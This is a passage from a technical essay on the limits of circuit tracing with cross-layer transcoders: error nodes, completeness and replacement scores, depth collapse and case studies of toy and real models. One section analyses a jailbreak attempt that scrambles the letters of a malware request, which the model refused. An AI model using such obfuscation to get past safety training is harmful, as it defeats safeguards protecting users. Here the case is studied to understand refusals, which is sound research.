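Most circuit tracing in 2026 still freezes attention. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs from them. They list frozen attention first among its limitations and call attention attribution an important next step. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freezes attention patterns in models that read images as well as text. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026) and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also treat attention as constant.

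Draye and colleagues plan to make attention sparser, following *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), by training a finished language model further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), fewer components then mediate each edge, which makes the graphs easier to analyze. But the 2025 work still froze attention when it computed its graphs, so they don't show what caused an attention pattern, even though a sparser pattern is easier to read and to explain by hand. The graphs also describe the retrained model, which may not make its choices in the same way as the original.

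The clearest exception comes from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, whose complete replacement models replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone can now generate graphs from this kind of model for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on the interpretability platform Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that attention has its own nodes in these graphs. Selecting an attention node shows the query and key features that contributed most to where it attends, singly and in pairs.

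The attention nodes come from low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), described in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025). Lorsa replaces a layer's heads with a much larger set of simple heads, only a few of which are active on any token. Each simple head moves information along a single direction, and groups of them share newly learned QK circuits. Luger and colleagues object that Lorsa splits a behavior like induction, which can copy almost anything, across many heads, and that the QK circuits are still complicated.

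The new QK circuits also bring back the problem of faithfulness. The 2025 paper presents it as a strength that Lorsa doesn't merely copy the original QK circuits, but this means that the query and key features in the panel explain why a *Lorsa* head attended to option B. To find out whether the model's own heads attended there for the same reason, a researcher has to test the original model, as Kamath and colleagues did when they moved the "correct answer" features from one option to another.

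## A garbled request: error nodes hide where features came from

A trace can also stop when it reaches an error node, which has no incoming edges to follow. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt where this happened across almost the entire input. The prompt was an attempted jailbreak, a request written to get past a model's safety training. The user asked for malicious software but scrambled the letters of the request, and the model refused.

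The graph shows refusal-related features at the end of the prompt, on the tokens that open the model's reply. On the scrambled tokens, almost every node is an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal features came from. The graph fits two explanations. The model may have unscrambled the words, understood the request and refused because of its content. Or it may have refused because the text looked like a trick, without working out what the user wanted. The difference matters in practice because a model that refuses for the second reason might also refuse a harmless message full of typos.

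The model may even unscramble a word through a small search, comparing several readings and keeping the one that fits the surrounding words. If it did so here, the candidates and the comparison are somewhere inside the error nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues don't find the result surprising, because scrambled text is unlike most of what the CLT was trained on. They also say their dictionaries (the sets of features a transcoder has learned) are too small to include every concept the model might have learned. They found interesting mechanisms in their other examples despite the error nodes, so the garbled request is an extreme case. But no CLT reconstructs the MLPs perfectly, and it misses a fair amount of their computation in ordinary cases too.

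### How much the transcoders miss

The usual measure is the normalised reconstruction error, roughly the share of variation in the MLP outputs that the transcoder fails to reproduce. The largest CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained had an error of about 11.5% on their 18-layer model and 21.7% on Haiku.

Even an error of 11.5% is enough to change the model's output. With this CLT, the freely running replacement model, which leaves the errors out, matched the original model's next token on only half of the test prompts.

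Open CLTs from 2026 miss somewhat more. Draye and colleagues report that theirs leave about 20–30% of the variance unexplained for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Their best left 27% unexplained, and one trained with the common JumpReLU recipe left 32%. These CLTs have about 1.2 million features in total, while the largest one for Haiku has 30 million, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the technique has improved.

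An average over layers also doesn't show which layers have the largest errors. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed each layer ten active features per token, the unexplained share was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. Their own method fixes only the total, at 360 active features per token, so the number in each layer can vary. With this method, the CLT used fewer features in the last layers and more in the middle ones, but this lowered the error in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

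Transcoders reconstruct the middle layers worst, which makes search harder to find. Early features mostly recognise tokens and late ones mostly promote particular outputs, while the more abstract features tend to be in the middle. If a model compares candidates anywhere, it probably does much of that work there.

### Completeness and replacement

Reconstruction error doesn't tell us how much of a particular graph we can trace, because a large error may have little effect on the output and a small one may decide it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use two scores based on influence. Both start from the edges in absolute value, scaled so that each node's inputs sum to one. Call the matrix of these shares $\hat{A}$. Adding up its powers gives the influence along paths of every length:

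$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots$$

The entry $B_{t,v}$ is the total influence of node $v$ on the output $t$. If we trace influence backwards from the output, every path ends at either an embedding or an error node. The replacement score is the fraction that ends at embeddings:

$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{embeddings}} B_{t,e}.$$

A path counts towards this score only if it runs all the way from the prompt to the output without starting at an error node. The completeness score is more lenient. For each node $v$ that has inputs, let $f_v$ be the fraction of its input that comes from features and embeddings. Completeness is the average of these fractions, weighted by each node's influence on the output:

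$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}},$$

where the output itself counts with a weight of one. A node whose inputs are mostly features raises this score even if those features get their own input from error nodes.

The earlier example with invented numbers shows the difference. The target received 2.0 units from one feature, 0.5 from a second and 1.5 from an error node. The first feature got a quarter of its input from another error node. Suppose the target is the output and everything else comes from the prompt.

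| Node | Influence on the output | Share of its input from features and embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 1 | 0.625 |
| First feature | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second feature | 0.125 | 1 |

The replacement score is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.125 × 1 = 0.50. The completeness score is (0.625 + 0.375 + 0.125) / 1.625 = 0.69. So a graph can have a completeness score of 0.69 even though half of the influence on its output has no known source.

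Ameisen and colleagues give scores for one example prompt, a sentence about patent examiners that ends in "telephone". With a CLT, completeness was 0.80 and replacement 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, completeness was nearly the same at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37. Zhuo and colleagues instead averaged over 100 prompts, again chosen to exclude trivial predictions, and their best CLT scored 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement. Draye and colleagues report about 0.95 and 0.8 for their smaller models.

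### What a high score can hide

The scores above describe unpruned graphs, which are too large to read. Pruning lowers the scores, because whatever a researcher removes counts as unexplained. For another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues show a graph of 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87. The default settings left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and a stricter threshold left 27 nodes and 0.58. The researchers left out still more in the simplified diagrams in their case studies, which they chose not to score.

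A high score also doesn't mean that the graph is readable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph built from all of a model's original MLP neurons, which transcoders were supposed to improve on, has a replacement score of 1.0 because nothing is missing from it. With only 10 to 100 active units, Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than a comparable selection of neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. A feature also counts as explained even if its label is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues consider the gap between labels and what features represent another major source of error, and neither score measures it.

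Taking absolute values also favors features over error nodes. If two features contribute +3 and −2 to a node, they count as 5 units of influence. If the transcoder had missed both, their effects would have partly cancelled inside one error node, which would count as 1 unit. More active features can therefore raise the scores without improving the reconstruction. In the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, the JumpReLU transcoder had the worst reconstruction of four but the second-best replacement score, which they attribute to its larger number of active features.

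Finally, the scores depend on the prompt. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) computed both scores for graphs of 300 conversations, using autoencoder features, and found that they rose with conversation length. The reason is unclear. Longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or token embeddings may matter less in them. Either way, a score of 0.8 on one set of prompts may not mean the same as 0.8 on another.

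### Why repeated steps suffer most

The two scores differ most clearly in a long chain. Suppose each step of a computation depends on the one before, and at each step features carry 90% of the influence and error nodes carry the other 10%. Completeness is 0.90 however long the chain is, but the replacement score is 0.9 raised to the number of steps, so it falls as the chain gets longer.

| Steps in the chain | Traceable if features carry 90% at each step | Traceable if features carry 80% at each step |
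| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 81% | 64% |
| 4 | 66% | 41% |
| 8 | 43% | 17% |

This is a simplified illustration, not a measurement. Real graphs branch, losses differ from step to step, and some information reaches the output directly from the prompt. Still, it gives a plausible reading of the patent example, in which a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 correspond to a chain of about two steps, and 0.78 and 0.37 to a chain of four. CLTs have shorter paths than per-layer transcoders, which improves the score, but sometimes the paths are shorter only because the CLT skips steps that the original model performs.

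A search that refines its candidates over eight layers is the kind of computation this table describes, because each round works on the results of the previous one. A reader starting from the output could see the last round or two fairly well but lose the earlier ones, so the search would look like a short computation on inputs of unknown origin. A model that looked up an answer in one step and then refined it could look similar.

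The losses may also be uneven. If features carry 90% of the influence at seven steps and none at the eighth, nothing before the eighth can be traced. A search might well have such a step, for example if its evaluation used an unusual quantity for which the transcoder had learned no features. This is roughly what happened with the garbled request, where the first step failed.

### Why matching outputs explain nothing

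The local replacement model reproduces the original model's outputs exactly on the garbled request, as it does on any prompt, but it would do so with any transcoder. The outputs would match even with a transcoder that always outputs zero, and the graph would then contain no features.

Adding an error term back corrects the transcoder's output without reproducing how the MLP computed it. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes, the error terms are specific to one input, so the local model behaves like the original only on that input. Suppose an MLP multiplies its input by 3 and the transcoder multiplies it by 2. On an input of 1, the MLP gives 3 and the transcoder gives 2, so the error term is 1. The local model therefore computes $2x + 1$, which is correct for $x = 1$. On an input of 2, the original gives 6 but the local model gives 5, because the error term is still 1.

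The original's output rose by 3 and the local model's by 2. With four such layers in a row, the same change at the start would move the original's output by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 and the local model's by 16, about a fifth as much. An experimenter who compared only the undisturbed outputs would not notice this difference.

Ameisen and colleagues ran several tests that did disturb the model. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph in turn and measured how much the activations of later features changed in the original model. They compared these changes with the influence the graph had assigned to each pair of features, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.72. This correlation compares rankings, so it would be 1 if pairs with more influence in the graph always showed larger effects. Both quantities were unsigned, so the test didn't check whether one feature excites or inhibits another.

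The result is encouraging, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions are almost bound to confirm the direct edges, since these are linear effects of one feature on another and the experiments keep attention fixed. Indirect effects are the real test. If the graph has A exciting B and B exciting C, then suppressing A will weaken B more or less automatically, but it may not weaken C.

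The same perturbation, applied to the local replacement model and the original, produced effects one layer later with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves at least 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the squared effect unaccounted for, however well the sizes match.

As the discrepancies compounded over further layers, the effects became gradually less accurate in direction and badly wrong in size. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the MLPs better, but the directions became slightly less faithful and the sizes worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that much of the error in size comes from freezing the normalisation, which in the original model would rescale the stream after a disturbance. If they are right, the error terms explain only part of the inaccuracy.

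These results look worse than those of the case studies, where interventions usually did what the graphs predicted, but the case studies use coarser tests. They typically change whole groups of features, check only whether other groups go up or down, and use whichever layer gives the largest effect. To change the output noticeably, Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activation, because setting them to zero wasn't enough. They suspect this is because the interventions capture only part of a mechanism, even when the features play the expected role. Neither a readable path in the graph nor a good match one layer later is enough to establish a claim like "the comparison in layer 6 determined the choice in layer 14". Testing that claim requires changing the comparison in the original model and checking whether the later choice changes too.

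### Are the errors just noise?

This matters because error nodes appear to contain more than noise (small inaccuracies with no bearing on what the model is computing). The most detailed evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear map to predict the autoencoder's error at a given point from the model's activation there. The map could not predict the errors if they were unrelated to the content of the activation.

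It predicted about half of the error vector, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the autoencoder. It predicted the size of the error better, explaining 70–95% of the variance in most layers. Large autoencoders also failed mostly on the same tokens as small ones. So the errors have a lot of structure, and a bigger dictionary doesn't just move them to different tokens.

To test whether the structure in the errors affects the model's output, Engels and colleagues split the errors into a linearly predictable part and the rest, and added each part back to the autoencoder's reconstruction while the model ran. Each part improved next-token predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so both affect the output. Wes Gurnee had earlier found that autoencoder errors damage a model's predictions more than random changes of equal size. In later experiments by others, the extra damage disappeared when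 the random change was a difference between two real activations. Autoencoder errors may therefore be no more harmful than other changes that resemble real activations, but they do more harm than arbitrary noise.

The contents of the errors are less clear. Some of the error seems to be ordinary features that the autoencoder hasn't learned yet. Engels and colleagues trained one new autoencoder on the linearly predictable part of the error and another on the remaining, nonlinear part. The first explained about 46% of its part and the second about 41%. The second's features were also about five percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. A better procedure for choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3–5% but barely reduced the nonlinear part. In the middle layers they examined, the nonlinear part also stayed about the same size as the autoencoders grew,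 as long as the number of active features was fixed.

Engels and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear part of the error probably doesn't consist of missing features and may never go away, even with larger autoencoders. It might contain nonlinear combinations of features. An evaluation in a search could be something like this, for instance a score that depends on how several properties of a candidate fit together. This is speculation, and the evidence concerns autoencoders. A transcoder has a different task, imitating what an MLP does to its input, so the proportions of linear and nonlinear error could be quite different.

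*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), a more recent paper on transcoders, bears on the question less directly. Its classifier looks for faulty steps in a model's written reasoning and uses the total and average influence of the error nodes as possible warning signs. But it also uses the number of features, their activations, the density of the graph and other statistics, so its performance can't show how informative the error nodes are by themselves.

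The scaling results from Zhuo and colleagues suggest that at least some of what CLTs miss consists of learnable features. Doubling the dictionary size reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features reduced it by about 9%. At that rate, halving the error with a larger dictionary alone would take about 76 times as many features, or about 90 million for Qwen3-8B-Base. They tested only a fourfold range of dictionary sizes, so the error could level off at larger sizes, as it seems to for autoencoders.

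It might take less work to trace the errors themselves. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the autoencoder outputs of the components just before it, and could account for 6–10% of it. In an attribution graph, this would give error nodes a few incoming edges. It probably wouldn't help much with the garbled request, because the nodes further back on the scrambled tokens are almost all error nodes too.

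## A two-step Boolean circuit: the transcoder skips the middle step

A graph can have no error nodes and still misdescribe a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrates this on a toy network whose workings were known in advance because its weights were set by hand. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the expression is true when a differs from b and c differs from d, which happens for 4 of the 16 possible inputs.

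The network has two MLP layers and no attention. Its first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if they match, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, which combines the results:

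$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

The circuit outputs 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

They trained a CLT on the MLP activations from all 16 inputs, with 32 features per layer, and trained per-layer transcoders for comparison. Both reconstructed the network perfectly. But with enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT had about two active features per input, all in the first layer.

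### One input through both versions

The expression is true when a = +1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = +1. For this input, the first layer of the original network gives e = 1, f = 0, g = 0 and h = 1. The second layer then computes 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1.

The per-layer transcoders keep both steps. The first layer's transcoder reproduces e, f, g and h. The second layer's transcoder reads only these four values and fires when both XORs are true.

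The CLT works like a lookup table. Only 8 of its 32 first-layer features ever activate. Four represent the four inputs that make the expression true, and the other four detect that one of the XORs is false. On our input, only one feature is active. It writes e = 1 and h = 1 through its decoder for the first layer, and i = 1 through its decoder for the second. A feature could activate on only this input by computing, for instance, ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3), which is 1 here and 0 on the other fifteen inputs. On inputs that make the expression false, two or three features are active, and their contributions to i cancel.

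The difference shows up if we erase e after the first layer has written it and before the second layer reads it:

| | e, f, g, h | i | i after erasing e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CLT | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The original now computes 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The CLT still gives 1, because its first-layer feature writes the answer regardless of what happens to e.

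The completeness and replacement scores would not detect this. Perfect reconstruction leaves no errors to add back, so both would be 1.0. Ameisen and colleagues had hoped that making a CLT reproduce every layer's output, rather than only the model's final one, would keep it close to the model's own mechanisms. This CLT reproduces every layer's output but doesn't compute the second layer's output from the first's.

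### Does it matter if the outputs agree?

Commenters on the work reasonably objected that a single layer can compute this function, so perhaps a one-layer circuit is an acceptable description of it. One of them cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1.

A lookup table made of four features like the one above does fail on such inputs. Set a = 1.5, b = −1.5, c = 1 and d = 1. The original network gets e = 3 − 1 = 2 and i = 2 − 1 = 1, even though c and d match. In the lookup table, the two features closest to firing both compute ReLU(3 + 0 − 3) = 0, so i is 0. The table and the network agree on all 16 training inputs but are different functions. (The original's answer is wrong as logic, but a replacement model is supposed to copy the network's mistakes too.)

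One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than this. Two circuits can give the same outputs even on new inputs and still work differently, as two methods of multiplying numbers do. The stricter standard matters to anyone looking for search, because they need to know whether the model stores answers in a table or works them out, and both can give the same outputs on every input anyone has tried.

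### Why training favors the shortcut

The sparsity penalty on a feature depends on its activation times the norm, or length, of its concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes to four layers with a decoder vector of norm 1 for each, the concatenated vector has norm √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. With sixteen layers, it has norm 4. If a separate feature wrote to each layer instead, the norms would add up to 4 and 16. The norm used in the penalty therefore grows only as the square root of the number of layers a single feature writes to.

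The tanh further reduces the added penalty for writing to extra layers. Suppose the quantity inside it is 2 when a feature writes to one layer, which gives a penalty of tanh(2) = 0.964. A second decoder of the same size raises the quantity to 2.83 and the penalty to 0.993, an increase of 0.029. A new feature of the same strength in the later layer would add 0.964, about 33 times as much. So if an early feature can predict a late output at all, the penalty strongly favors using it instead of a new feature.

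TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, don't penalize decoder norms, so a feature can have extra decoders without a penalty. In the version that Zhuo and colleagues trained, extra decoders may even help a feature stay active. That version ranks features by activation times the norm of the joined decoder and keeps the highest, so a feature that writes to more layers ranks higher at the same activation.

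A shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to do the same job, but this need not push the CLT back towards the real steps, because the penalty applies only to features that are active on the current input. With ten XORs instead of two, a table with an entry for every true combination would need 1,024 entries, while the original design would need only 21 neurons. However, the 1,023 entries that are inactive on a given input would add nothing to the penalty. The size of the dictionary limits the table, and the largest CLT for Haiku has 30 million features. Some computations still have far too many cases for any dictionary, and Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be infeasible there.

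### Amplification or a chain of steps

CLTs let features write to many layers because several consecutive layers of a model often act like one large MLP, each adding a bit more of the same feature. Per-layer transcoders represent this as a string of near-duplicate features, which a CLT can merge into one without losing any step of the reasoning. In a multi-step circuit, however, a later layer turns the output of an earlier layer into something else, as the second-layer neuron does with e and h, so merging the two layers removes a step.

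If the earlier layer's output is nearly orthogonal to the later layer's, the earlier layer is not just strengthening the same feature. A better test of whether the later layer uses the earlier layer's result is to remove what the earlier layer wrote from the later layer's input, leaving the rest of the stream alone. The later layer's contribution will disappear or change if it depends on that intermediate result, but will remain if both layers work independently from the same earlier information.

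Switching off a neuron or a whole layer doesn't distinguish the two kinds of circuit, since either one gets weaker when it loses a part. Blocking the intermediate result from reaching the second step is easy in the Boolean network, where every value has its own direction. In a language model, someone first has to find the direction of the suspected intermediate result, and the transcoder's features won't show it if the transcoder has merged the two steps into one.

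Ameisen and colleagues give an example that falls somewhere between amplification and a chain of steps. The prompt is the analogy *Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:*, which the model should complete with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contains a path of length 7 in which Copenhagen features each activate the next. The CLT collapses these into features at layer 1. The per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, which starts a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this chain. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the underlying model behaves this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

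For this prompt, the influence-weighted average path from the input tokens to the output was 2.3 edges long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. A two-edge path goes from a token to a feature and then to the output, so paths in the CLT graph have few intermediate steps on average.

Ameisen and colleagues count the shorter paths among the main advantages of CLTs. A reader has fewer links to interpret, and a single missing feature is less likely to break a chain. For seven Copenhagen features in a row, the merged version is probably the better summary. But the Copenhagen and Denmark features form a small feedback process across layers, and the mechanism that removes the repetition also removes this process.

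### Signs of collapse in real models

The correct circuits in real language models are unknown, so the evidence there is indirect. If CLTs shift work into early features, those features should be unusually active. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small under matched conditions, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active in each. The CLT's first layer had many more active features than its later layers, often more than three times as many, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers.

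Results from Zhuo and colleagues on Qwen3-8B-Base partly agree. Their CLT could distribute 360 active features over 36 layers. It used 13.8 in layer 3, more than seemed necessary for a layer that is easy to reconstruct, and only 0.9 in the last layer. Zhuo and colleagues give the same explanation, that early features can also write to later layers with little downside. However, the number of active features peaked in the middle, at 14.4 in layer 16, so the extreme concentration in the first layer may be specific to GPT-2 small or to how that CLT was trained.

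A further comparison used attribution graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma 2 2B, adding up the positive contributions to the most likely next token layer by layer. With per-layer transcoders, the running total grew roughly linearly with depth. With a CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1. The two sets of transcoders came from different developers, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

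Neither pattern proves that the CLTs skip steps. If a concept appears early and persists through ten layers, a perfectly faithful CLT will represent it once, in an early feature with many decoders. That CLT will have more early activity and attribution than per-layer transcoders, which have to represent the concept ten times.

A 2025 review by several research groups (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) lists as an open question what the cross-layer links correspond to in the original models. One hypothesis is that MLPs pass some information along roughly linearly, and that the links capture this. If so, per-layer transcoders with an added linear connection from input to output should do about as well as CLTs. In tests on GPT-2, these modified transcoders reconstructed the MLPs better than ordinary per-layer transcoders but did not produce significantly better graphs.

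CLTs also keep some intermediate steps, since Anthropic used them in its original case studies and found multi-step reasoning in Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues describe replications on Gemma 2 2B in which the graph for *The state containing Dallas has its capital in* shows "Texas" features followed by "say Austin" features, alongside shortcuts straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model might use both routes, or a transcoder could have produced the shortcuts by skipping "Texas". Only an intervention on the model could distinguish these explanations.

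### The MIT license: two graphs, two explanations

The MIT license, a short legal text attached to much software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability. It might simply have memorized the phrase, or it might combine its memory of the license with general knowledge of grammar.

The per-layer graph supports the second explanation. One group of late features promotes any form of "sell", including "sold" and "sale". Another is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs, like "edit", "build" and "install". Together they single out "sell". Some direct connections from the license's words may also represent memorization.

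The CLT graph has no counterpart to the general verb features. It has a "say sell" feature and another that fires on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both get most of their input from features in layers 0 and 1, which identify single tokens or fire almost everywhere. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that the model had memorized the text and used no general grammar.

Some evidence from the original model favors the per-layer version. The verb features fired in the expected places on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell". On an invented license with a similar list, the same steering shifted the predictions towards "publishing", "printing" and "licensing", so the features affect verb forms beyond this one text.

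That doesn't settle how the model normally produces "sell". A model can respond to a direction when an experimenter pushes on it without otherwise relying on it, and the features missed 9 of the 20 prompts. The model may still be looking the phrase up, with the per-layer transcoders adding structure that isn't there. A commenter also suggested that this CLT had just missed one middle-layer feature. The reply was that the sparsity loss rewards missing such features, so this shouldn't be an isolated case. The loss does create that incentive, but one example can't show how often it leads a CLT to miss features.

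### Per-layer transcoders can be wrong too

Per-layer transcoders got the Boolean network right, but a per-layer graph isn't always correct. Each transcoder has to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's own input, which leaves less room for a different mechanism. Still, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) showed that even a transcoder for a single layer can get the mechanism wrong.

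Olah's network computes the absolute value of each input, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder normally recovers these two parts. Olah then made one data point, with a value of 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, recur in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature specifically for this point, because activating one special feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating three general ones. The network itself has not memorized the point and processes it like any other input.

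The special feature produces the right output at the repeated point, but it makes each output depend on inputs that shouldn't affect it. Suppose it computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to the first three outputs. At the repeated point, each output is 1. If x₁ rises to 1.1, only the first output should rise, but the feature raises all three. In an attribution graph, each output would appear to depend on two irrelevant inputs.

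Olah found that such features depend on both repetition and sparsity pressure. The MIT license must be among the most frequently repeated texts in web data and code, so a transcoder could memorize it for the same reason, regardless of how the model processes it. The CLT's explanation could therefore be wrong because of memorization as well as depth collapse.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured faithfulness in a real model, Gemma 3 4B, by comparing the Jacobian of an MLP with that of its transcoder. The Jacobian records how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.3 at the layer the paper examined most closely. Nearly all of the agreement came from features that closely matched a single neuron of the original MLP, and the other features reached only about 0.05 by themselves. Olah notes that superposition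 blurs the original model's Jacobian, so a perfect match isn't the goal, but 0.3 is too low to treat per-layer transcoders as a reliable ground truth.

In the same paper's preliminary test of two open CLTs, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron at the layer where it read its input, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. The paper takes this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The result is suggestive at best, because a feature that correctly merges work from five layers would also be unlikely to match a single neuron in one of them.

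### Proposed fixes

Lange and his co-workers thought the most promising near-term fix was to penalize the sum of a feature's decoder norms instead of the norm of the joined vector. The penalty for writing to four layers would then be 4 instead of 2. They had not tried this, but a commenter tried it while training CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how active features were spread over the layers. The change also widened the range of decoder norms, which made the penalty harder to tune. The experiment was informal and didn't check whether the circuits had become more faithful.

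The tanh may explain the result. In the earlier example, one decoder gave a penalty of 0.964. If the norms are added, a second decoder raises the quantity inside the tanh from 2 to 4 and the penalty to 0.999. The second layer then adds 0.035 to the penalty, up from 0.029 with the square root. Both are far less than the 0.964 that a new feature adds. So for strongly active features, the penalty mostly depends on the number of features, however many layers each one writes to, and the square root is not the main problem.

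Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would also take much less compute. Features could still skip steps within their five layers, but not jump from the first layer to the last. Penalizing uneven activity across layers would be simpler, though it could cause a CLT to learn spurious features for layers that do very little.

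Another option is to train for faithfulness directly. Olah added a loss term that penalizes differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. In his toy model, this removed the memorized feature, though some of the others remained slightly distorted. In principle, the penalty should also detect the skipped step in the Boolean network. On our example input, the second-layer neuron responds to changes in e, f, g and h, but the CLT has no active second-layer feature to respond. Olah tried the method on only one layer, and warns that transcoders might learn to reduce the penalty without becoming more faithful.

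*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested a related idea on per-layer transcoders in a real model. An extra loss term pulled each feature towards a combination of a few of the MLP's neurons. The Jacobians matched better than with ordinary training, but the unexplained variance rose by 0.018 and the model's predictions got somewhat worse. No one has yet tested these ideas carefully on CLTs.

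### A loop that refines its answer

Depth collapse could hide an iterative computation completely. For example, three layers might improve an estimate by each adding half the remaining gap between the estimate and the right value. If the right value is 8 and the estimate starts at 0, the layers add 4, 2 and 1, bringing the estimate to 4, then 6, then 7.

If a CLT has an early feature for "the value is 8", that feature can write 4, 2 and 1 to the three layers, which gives a perfect reconstruction. An edge in the graph adds up everything a feature writes at every layer, so the graph would show one arrow from the early feature to the output, with a weight of 7, and no rounds or intermediate estimates.

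If an experimenter resets the estimate to 0 after the first layer, the original network adds 4 and then 2, ending at 6, close to the undisturbed result. The CLT still adds 2 and 1, so it ends at 3. Recovery from a disturbance is good evidence of a loop, and a researcher can test for it in the original model without a transcoder. If the loop were a search that dropped one candidate per round, an early CLT feature could write the winner directly, and the graph would show neither the losing candidates nor the comparisons that eliminated them.

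This should happen most easily with familiar problems. A dictionary can hold an entry for a common question and its answer, but not for every new problem. On an unfamiliar problem, the CLT has to keep some intermediate features or leave the later rounds to error nodes. Researchers looking for search should therefore prefer prompts unlikely to resemble anything in the transcoder's training data, even though reconstruction will probably be worse on them.

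Attention also limits how much a CLT can collapse. The Boolean network has no attention, so all the information is available at the first layer. In a language model, a feature can use only the information that has reached its token position by the layer it reads from. If each round of a loop needs information that attention has just brought from another token, no first-layer feature can compute the later rounds. A loop that runs within one position is therefore much easier to collapse than one that keeps exchanging information between positions.

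## A rhyming couplet: planning across tokens and the candidates that lose

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have improvised a sensible line and chosen a rhyme only when it got to the last word, or it might have picked the last word first and written a line that leads up to it.

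In the attribution graph for "rabbit", important parts of the circuit are on the line break, before the second line begins. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with rhyme features and meaning features both promoting "rabbit" at the end of the line. Instead, features on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with "it", which then activate "rabbit" and "habit" features on the newline token. These candidate features have positive edges to "say rabbit" features at the last position, which raise the "rabbit" output. Other features in the full graph promote pieces of possible words, such as the "ab" sound in "grab".

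So Haiku had two candidates active at once, six words before it had to write either one. This is the strongest evidence so far that a transcoder graph can reveal something like search.

### Changing the plan at the line break

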